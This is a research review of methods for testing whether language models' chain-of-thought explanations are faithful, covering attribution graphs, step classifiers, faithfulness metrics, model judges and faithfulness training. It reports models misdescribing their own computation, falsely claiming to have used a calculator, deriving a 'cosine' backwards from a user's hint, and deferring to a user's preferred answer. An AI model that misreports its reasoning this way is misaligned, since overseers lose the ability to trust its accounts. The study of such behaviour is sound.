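*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) illustrates this with a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had one route from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. The researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", so the intervention met the flip-to-target criterion.

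Lindsey and colleagues rightly give most weight to effects on the model's output, because other checks are weaker. Their technique holds the changed activations in place up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer respond as the graph predicts by construction.

### Adding 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows two main routes running in parallel. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other works out the last digit, using features that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promote an answer ending in 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described the school method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

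Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit route but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of either number disrupted the size estimate without affecting the last-digit route. These results are good evidence that the two routes are separate.

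The exact answers are harder to explain. An answer of 98 would make sense if the model had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise treating such explanations of specific numbers with skepticism.

The evidence that the model's explanation is wrong is less direct. The researchers intervened on a bare sum and connected the results to the conversation by finding the same features in the conversation's graph. That graph showed no carrying step, although the substitute model could have missed one. An earlier test on Llama 3.1 8B provides similar evidence, since deleting an apparent carry signal barely affected that model's addition. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and to add by a separate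 process.

### Working backwards from 4

A second set of examples involves reasoning written before the answer. When asked to use the square root of 0.64, the model wrote 0.8, and its graph showed it computing the square root of 64. When asked to use the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate directly, it claimed to have used a calculator, which was false because it didn't have one. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, but Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge they could have missed one. The model might, for instance, have used the fact that cosines of random angles tend to be close to 1 or -1.

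In the third example, the prompt said that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model had to find a cosine and multiply it by 5, and it wrote that the cosine was 0.8, the value needed to reach the user's answer. The graph showed that this number came from the hinted 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, so the model had divided 4 by 5 and presented the result as a cosine.

Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" made the model less likely to write 0.8. Suppressing those for "4 / 5 → 0.8" made responses beginning with 8 less likely. When the researchers changed the number in the hint, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new number. When they gave a hint with the square root problem, the model sometimes second-guessed itself but always reached the correct answer.

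Changing the hint, as in an ordinary hint test, is enough to show that the suggested answer determined the result. The graph also shows where the hint entered the reasoning and what the model did with it. It doesn't explain why the model used the hint, because that depends on the attention weights, which the method keeps fixed.

### What the graphs miss

Fixed attention weights seriously limit the study of reasoning traces, because a model uses attention to retrieve its earlier steps. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered B because of a feature active on the text after "(B)", but it did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year.

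The substitute also leaves part of the computation unexplained. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, its normalised error was 21.7 per cent, which appears in the graphs as uninterpretable error nodes. On one prompt with deliberately scrambled spelling, the graph showed almost nothing but error nodes for the scrambled words. A step missing from the graph is therefore much weaker evidence than one that appears there and passes an intervention test.

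Human interpretation is another source of error. From text examples alone, the researchers thought a feature meant "the sum ends in 5" when it meant "6 plus 9". They corrected this by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but nobody can list every situation in which a feature for a motive such as pleasing the user should be active. As a safeguard, Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions.

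The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published successful cases. So the cosine example shows that a model can work backwards from a hint while appearing to calculate, but not how often this happens. The researchers also had a clear guess about what they would find, which someone checking an unfamiliar trace wouldn't have.

### Detecting wrong steps

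An experienced researcher needs an hour or two to understand a graph, and longer to test it. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues instead trained a program to judge reasoning steps from the shape of their graphs. They presented this method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

They replaced the MLPs in Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders, one per layer, and drew a graph at the last token of each reasoning step. From each graph they calculated a list of numbers in three groups:

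- overall properties, such as the number of active features and the model's uncertainty about the next token
- the strength, influence and layer of the active features
- the structure of the connections, such as their density and the shortest path from the prompt to the output.

A gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, used these numbers to predict whether the step was correct. For logic and arithmetic expressions, the researchers kept a label only if a larger language model and a program agreed on it. For school maths problems, they relied on the language model, with some manual checks. They also discarded everything after the first mistake in a trace, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation from a wrong number should count as correct.

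The table compares the classifier with the best of ten simpler methods that use the model's output probabilities or activations. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

| Type of problem | Incorrect steps | Best simpler method | Graph classifier | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
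|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic expressions | 0.2% | 58.8% | 75.9% | 79% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 1.2% | 76.5% | 92.5% | 37% |
| School maths | 6.6% | 62.6% | 70.2% | 80% |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors. But even on arithmetic, 10,000 steps would include about 120 errors, and catching 114 of them would mean also flagging about 3,700 correct steps. The simple probes were also weak baselines on two of the three datasets. There, they worked best on the initial token representations, before the model had done any processing, so they made little use of its computation.

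The classifier performed poorly on kinds of problems it hadn't been trained on. After training on arithmetic, it scored 57.0 per cent on school maths, and after training on logic it scored 44.4 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three kinds together restored most of its performance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different patterns in the graph.

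The researchers then used a graph to correct a mistake. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model worked out 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 too early and got 105. The classifier flagged the early multiplication, and the researchers traced it to a very active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that had been too weak.

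These two repairs show that the features affected what the model wrote. They don't show why it chose the wrong operation, since blocking a last-layer feature that promotes multiplication could leave addition as the most likely output. The researchers also analysed the model with its transcoders in place, so the original Llama might respond differently.

The classifier predicts whether a step is correct, but a wrong step can still be faithful, like the miscalculated hypotenuse of 17. The active multiplication feature suggests that the trace described the early multiplication accurately. In the addition example, every line of the model's explanation was correct, but the model apparently used a different method. A perfect error detector would flag the multiplication and accept the explanation, whereas a test for unfaithful reasoning should do the opposite.

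### Scoring the mismatch

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, aimed at faithfulness directly. Their method, published in May 2026, represents each sentence of a trace in two ways. For the internal version, it picks a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different word would have changed what followed, draws a graph from those tokens, and compresses the graph into a list of numbers. For the external version, it averages the model's activations over the sentence at layer 15. It then links the sentences within each version by order and similarity, and measures how far apart the two versions are:

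$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \big[\alpha\,(A_{ij} - B_{kl})^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert x_i - y_k \rVert^2\big]\, \pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}.$$

$x_i$ and $y_k$ represent sentences in the two versions, and $A_{ij}$ and $B_{kl}$ are the strengths of the links between sentences. The matching $\pi$ pairs sentences to make the total as small as possible, and $\alpha$ sets how much the links count. A large distance is supposed to indicate an unfaithful trace.

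The external version also consists of the model's activations, so it isn't an interpretation of what the sentences mean. The researchers trained the method on labelled traces, reducing the distance for those labelled faithful and increasing it for those labelled unfaithful. A large distance therefore means that a trace resembles those labelled unfaithful. This means the distance isn't an independent measurement, and the score can only be as good as the labels.

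The traces came from *FaithCoT-Bench*, which has over 1,000 traces from four models, more than 300 of them labelled unfaithful. On Llama 3.1 8B's traces, the new method was 69 per cent accurate for logic questions and 78 per cent for questions about common misconceptions. If each dataset had the same share of unfaithful traces as the whole benchmark, calling every trace faithful would be about 70 per cent accurate. The method's F1 scores, which are more informative here, were 1.4 and 4.2 points higher than those of the best alternative, a language model acting as judge. If the benchmark is split evenly across models and datasets, each dataset has only about 60 Llama traces, so one or two traces could account for the smaller lead.

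The results for algebra and biology are unclear because the paper lists the two sets of scores in opposite orders in different places. The method leads on both subjects in one order, but in the other, a simpler method that tracks the answer's probability has a higher F1 score on biology (76.2 against 72.2).

Tracing fewer tokens reduced the time and memory needed. Shen and colleagues also trained the classifier from Circuit-based Reasoning Verification on the faithfulness labels, but it ran out of memory on two of the four datasets on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes. On the other two, the new method took 68 and 47 per cent less time and was more accurate. The new method still requires a transcoder for the model under study and full access to its internals.

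People assigned the labels by looking for visible signs of unfaithfulness in the traces, such as reasoning that seemed to justify a predetermined answer or steps that didn't connect. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies here, since these annotators couldn't see the computation either. Their reliance on the text would also explain why a language model that reads only the text comes close to the new method on logic questions. Shen and colleagues removed several parts of their method to see how much each contributed, but they didn't report a version trained on the sentence activations alone, which would have shown whether the traced graphs were needed.

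The two kinds of unfaithfulness did go with different kinds of distance. Apparent justifications correlated more with differences between matched sentences (0.58, against 0.22 for differences in links), and disconnected steps correlated more with differences in links (0.61, against 0.24 for matched sentences). The training objective didn't use these categories, so the pattern doesn't just repeat the labels. But disconnected sentences could change the links in the external version whatever the model had computed. A fluent false account, such as the carrying explanation for 36 + 59, shows no visible signs of unfaithfulness. Annotators would probably label it faithful, and training would then lead the method to give it a small distance.

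## How well the tests separate faithful from unfaithful explanations

The most direct way to check a faithfulness test is to see whether it distinguishes explanations known to be faithful from ones known to be unfaithful. But to label the explanations, researchers would have to know how the model reached its answers, which is usually what the test is meant to determine.

When two tests disagree, comparing their scores doesn't show which is right, and tests that agree may share a mistake. Zaman and Srivastava found that many traces that fail hint tests pass other tests, and text editing and patching give different scores for the same steps. Sun and colleagues accept that no gold-standard measure exists and treat all current tests as proxies.

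### Consistent outputs

Most tests change a model's input and compare its outputs before and after. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests measure only self-consistency, or whether a model's outputs fit together. A model that has learned to imitate both answers and explanations could produce a matching pair through separate internal processes.

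Claude 3.5 Haiku's stated method for adding 36 and 59 was to carry the 1. That method gives 95, so the explanation was consistent with the model's answer, but the attribution graph showed no carrying step.

Parcalabescu and Frank call self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They are right that it isn't sufficient, but whether it is necessary depends on the test. For example, a model that openly corrects a planted mistake keeps its answer and so fails the adding-mistakes test, even though its stated reasoning is accurate.

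Parcalabescu and Frank also ran the existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the results differed widely. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each word of the input contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. It estimates these contributions with Shapley values, which average a word's effect over different subsets of the other words. If a professor's remark in the input strongly affected the answer but hardly affected the explanation, the score would be low. But an explanation can draw on the right words and still describe the wrong operation, since any method of adding 36 and 59 uses both numbers. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP is another measure of self-consistency.

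### Two models, one answer

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, defined a test's diagnosticity as the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. For heat maps, they used random scores as the unfaithful explanation. The same approach doesn't work for written explanations, because random words don't form an explanation.

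Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, produce believable unfaithful explanations by editing what a model treats as fact. For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", they edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer no. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, and the reverse is true of the explanation about London. A good test should score the Berlin explanation higher than the London one when run on the Berlin copy.

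Causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs that a test ranks correctly:

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(\bar{\varepsilon},\,\tilde{\varepsilon}) \in Z} \mathbb{1}\big[F_{\bar{M}}(\bar{\varepsilon}) > F_{\bar{M}}(\tilde{\varepsilon})\big].$$

$Z$ is the set of pairs, $\bar{M}$ is the edited model under test, $\bar{\varepsilon}$ is the explanation faithful to it, and $\tilde{\varepsilon}$ is the unfaithful one. The bracket is 1 if the test $F$ scores the faithful explanation higher, and 0 otherwise.

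There were four tasks:

- Fact-checking used questions like the one about Paris.
- Analogy asked, for example, which country goes with Paris if Athens goes with Greece. A model can answer because both cities are capitals or because each is a city in its country, and the edit removes the first reason.
- Object counting asked how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. If an edit makes countertops fruit and grapes furniture, the answer is still two.
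- Multi-hop reasoning used 200 questions that require several facts, with one fact changed.

The seven tests were the four from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, CC-SHAP, counterfactual edits (which check whether an explanation mentions an added word) and simulatability (a version of forward simulation). CC-SHAP appears twice in the table because it can score explanations written before or after the answer. Each cell gives the score for Qwen 2.5 7B, then for Gemma 2 9B.

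| Test | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
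| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation before answer | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

Zaman and Srivastava compare these scores with 0.5, the score for guessing, and conclude that every test often failed to beat it. Paraphrasing was the most consistent, scoring above 0.5 in all eight cells and significantly so in five, but even at its best it ranked about four in ten pairs wrongly. On multi-hop reasoning, no test did significantly better than guessing. On fact-checking, the filler tokens test scored 0.824 for Qwen and 0.280 for Gemma, so it usually ranked the faithful explanation higher for Qwen and the unfaithful one higher for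 Gemma.

Simulatability and counterfactual edits score near zero because each produces only a yes-or-no result. The result is often the same for both explanations, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. Ties were almost unavoidable for simulatability here, because a reader would predict "no" from either explanation about Paris. Asking the reader to predict the model's answer to "Is Berlin the capital of France?" would separate the two explanations.

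Ties also explain much of the advantage of continuous scores, which record how far the answer's probability moves. For Qwen on fact-checking, early answering scored 0.030 as a yes-or-no test and 0.752 as a continuous one. Continuous versions scored higher in every such comparison, but breaking ties at random would also raise a score to about 0.5. Scores on multi-hop reasoning rose to roughly that level, from 0.050–0.085 to 0.440–0.515. The fact-checking result is better evidence that the size of the change carries information.

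### Did the edits work?

The comparison depends on the edited model using the new fact. In the main experiments, the researchers stated the fact in the prompt, but the model could answer without using it. To check whether it did, they measured how predictable the two explanations were for each model, expecting the faithful one to be more predictable. This held for nearly all fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogy pairs, perhaps because the edits contradicted well-known facts. The "faithful" label in the analogy task is therefore doubtful, and so are CC-SHAP's scores of 0.898 and 0.939 there.

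Zaman and Srivastava also tried MEMIT, which edits a model's weights. On fact-checking with Qwen, the score for filler tokens fell from 0.824 to 0.459 and the score for early answering from 0.752 to 0.484, so the two best results on the most reliable task disappeared. They report a correlation of 0.91 between the two editing methods on this task and infer that the choice of method makes little difference. But that correlation comes from the two yes-or-no tests, which score near zero with both methods. Across the other six rows, the correlation is about -0.4.

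Another weakness is that the researchers constructed the explanations to state the edited fact. When the models wrote their own explanations, the scores were generally lower, and on the analogy and object counting tasks the explanations often didn't mention the edit. A one-sentence explanation that contains a false fact is also very different from a 100-sentence trace that leaves out a hint.

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, built tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have computed. This let them automatically label 3,066 traces from ten models as faithful or unfaithful. Most tests performed close to chance, favoured one verdict and got worse on longer traces. The best test for whole traces had a 0.70 chance of ranking a random faithful trace above a random unfaithful one. A different test was best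 for single steps, at 0.59. Both required a lot of computation, and neither generalised to other settings.

These two studies share few weaknesses, so their agreement makes their conclusions somewhat more credible. However, the second study has labels only for tasks that reveal the intermediate steps, and a test might do better or worse on ordinary questions.

### Judges who read the trace

Jacovi and Goldberg ruled out having people judge whether a trace is faithful by reading it, because a reader sees the explanation and not the computation. A language model that reads only the text has the same problem, although either kind of reading would take much less work than running the tests.

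Du and colleagues found that language models were poor at identifying consequential steps, meaning those that changed a model's chance of reaching its final answer. They also trained models to do this. These models reached up to about half the highest score that measurement noise allowed on responses with wrong answers, but only 10 to 20 per cent of it on correct responses. Of the 0.5 per cent of steps in correct responses that the trained models rated most important, between 8 and 29 per cent were consequential.

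Wrong responses may be easier to judge because the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters did about as well as one with 27 billion, which suggests that much of the information the judges lack isn't in the text. The graduates tested by Levy and colleagues did no better, scoring close to chance even though each question included what the model would have written instead.

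*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested three models from 2025 as judges. It took 450 maths solutions in which people had approved every step, and used a language model to rewrite one step in each so that it sounded plausible but didn't follow. In the first task, the judges saw the solution up to that step and decided whether the step followed. In the second, they saw the whole solution and looked for the bad step. The table gives percentages.

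| Judge | Bad steps flagged | Good steps flagged | Bad step located exactly | Flawless solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 11.4 | 57.6 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 | 55.8 | 49.3 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 10.4 | 68.0 | 40.4 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most bad steps partly because it also flagged so many good ones. All three judges also overlooked missing reasoning. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70 per cent of the middle steps, the judges still scored the solutions about 3 out of 4 for completeness on average. The reference score, from GPT-4.1 when shown the deleted steps, was 2.17.

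Stronger models would probably do better on this benchmark, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can judge faithfulness. Because the errors are planted, the labels don't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation, which meets part of Jacovi and Goldberg's objection. But the labels record whether the written steps follow logically, so a model that scores well would flag the miscalculated hypotenuse of 17, even though a wrong step like that can be faithful if the model used it to reach its answer.

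Human labels may have a similar bias. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reanalysed the labels in *FaithCoT-Bench* and reports that 233 of the 340 traces marked unfaithful had wrong answers. Models may rationalise more when they are wrong. Or annotators may distrust reasoning because it led to a wrong answer, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg excluded gold labels as well. If annotators do this, a test tuned to their labels would partly detect mistakes.

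Researchers can still use judges for questions whose answers they can check against the text, such as whether a trace mentions the professor.

### Training a model to pass

If several tests measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the others. Sun and colleagues trained models with a method called FaithMATE, which generates several traces per question, scores them on one test and trains the model on the highest-scoring trace. In some runs, they also trained the model to avoid the lowest-scoring trace.

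Among the four tests that edit the trace, training on one improved the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons, somewhat more than the half expected if the changes were random. Training on adding mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that these two tests conflict because a model does well on paraphrasing by keeping its answer when the wording changes, but does well on the other three tests by changing its answer.

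Even successful transfer doesn't establish that the scores measure faithfulness. Sun and colleagues merged two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one trained on early answering and the other on filler tokens. The early-answering score rose from 0.12 to 0.38 and the adding-mistakes score from 0.10 to 0.23. But harmless rewording also shifted the answer's probability by 0.040, up from 0.022. The merged model may have become more sensitive to any change in its text, which would raise three of the four scores without making the trace a more accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

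In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) used a version of the hint test to train a model. The model answers a question with and without a cue, such as a professor's opinion. A second model reads the trace written with the cue and predicts the first model's answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its trace to state the cue's influence, and training makes the rewritten trace more likely and the original less likely.

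For gpt-oss-120b, this raised the second model's score by about 35 points. The score is the geometric mean of two rates, one for detecting a cue's influence and one for recognising when there was none. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the second model went from detecting 12 per cent of influenced answers to detecting 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. In one example, the trained model argued that eating a husband's doughnut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the user's preferred answer.

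A model that had merely learned a stock confession would also have produced it when the cue made no difference, so the low rate of false alarms matters. The improvement was also large for persuasive cues kept out of training, but much smaller for cues that argued against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34 to 72 per cent on persuasive cues but only from 53 to 57 per cent on dissuasive ones. When the second prompt was a more general variation on the question, training improved predictions by about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets this gain came from more predictable answers rather than better traces.

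Hase and Potts made the traces more useful for detecting that kind of influence, but their success changes what a high score means. Researchers plant hints to learn whether a model would also report influences that nobody planted. If a model has not been trained on planted hints, frequent reports of them are some evidence that it would. A model trained on them would report them often whether or not it reported other influences. A test that researchers keep out of training retains more of its value, but it loses some if it closely resembles the training tests or if they repeatedly choose the model that does best on it.

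### What one pass is worth

A test is useful as evidence to the extent that faithful traces pass it more often than unfaithful ones. In terms of odds,

$$\text{odds after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{faithful})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unfaithful})}.$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that 300 of 1,000 traces are faithful, and that a test passes 80 per cent of faithful traces and 40 per cent of unfaithful ones. Faithful traces pass twice as often, so a pass doubles the odds that a trace is faithful, from 3:7 to 6:7. Of the 520 traces that pass, 240 are faithful, so a pass raises the probability that a trace is faithful from 30 to 46 per cent. A failure is stronger evidence because it divides the odds by three. Of the 480 traces that fail, only 60 are faithful, or 12.5 per cent.

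Suppose that someone then trains the model to pass this test, and the pass rates rise to 95 per cent for faithful traces and 75 per cent for unfaithful ones. Far more traces pass, but a pass now raises the estimated probability that a trace is faithful only from 30 to 35 per cent.

A second test with the original pass rates would help a good deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. But suppose that 210 of the 700 unfaithful traces come from cases where the model follows any text it is given, even though its answer was already fixed. All 210 would pass both tests if both work by editing the text. If one in seven of the other 490 also passes each test, each test's overall pass rate is still 40 per cent, since 210 + 70 = 280. Only ten of those 490 would pass both tests, bringing the total that pass both to 220.

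| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Passed one test | 240 | 280 | 46% |
| Passed two tests with unrelated mistakes | 192 | 112 | 63% |
| Passed two tests with a shared flaw | 192 | 220 | 47% |

When the two tests share the flaw, passing the second test adds almost no evidence. Multiplying the two ratios as if the tests were independent would give 63 per cent instead of 47.

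Real tests overlap in what they catch and miss. For instance, replacing a trace with dots is nearly the same as cutting it before its first sentence, so the filler-token and early-answering tests should make many of the same mistakes. The judges in C2-Faith also tended to catch the same errors. If their successes had been independent, about 72 per cent of the planted errors would have been caught by all three judges, but the actual figure was 79.8 per cent.

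A hint test or a patching experiment would probably add more to a text-editing result than another text edit would, because its errors have different causes from those of a text edit. Researchers could measure how much more by taking traces already labeled faithful or unfaithful and counting how often two tests pass the same unfaithful trace.
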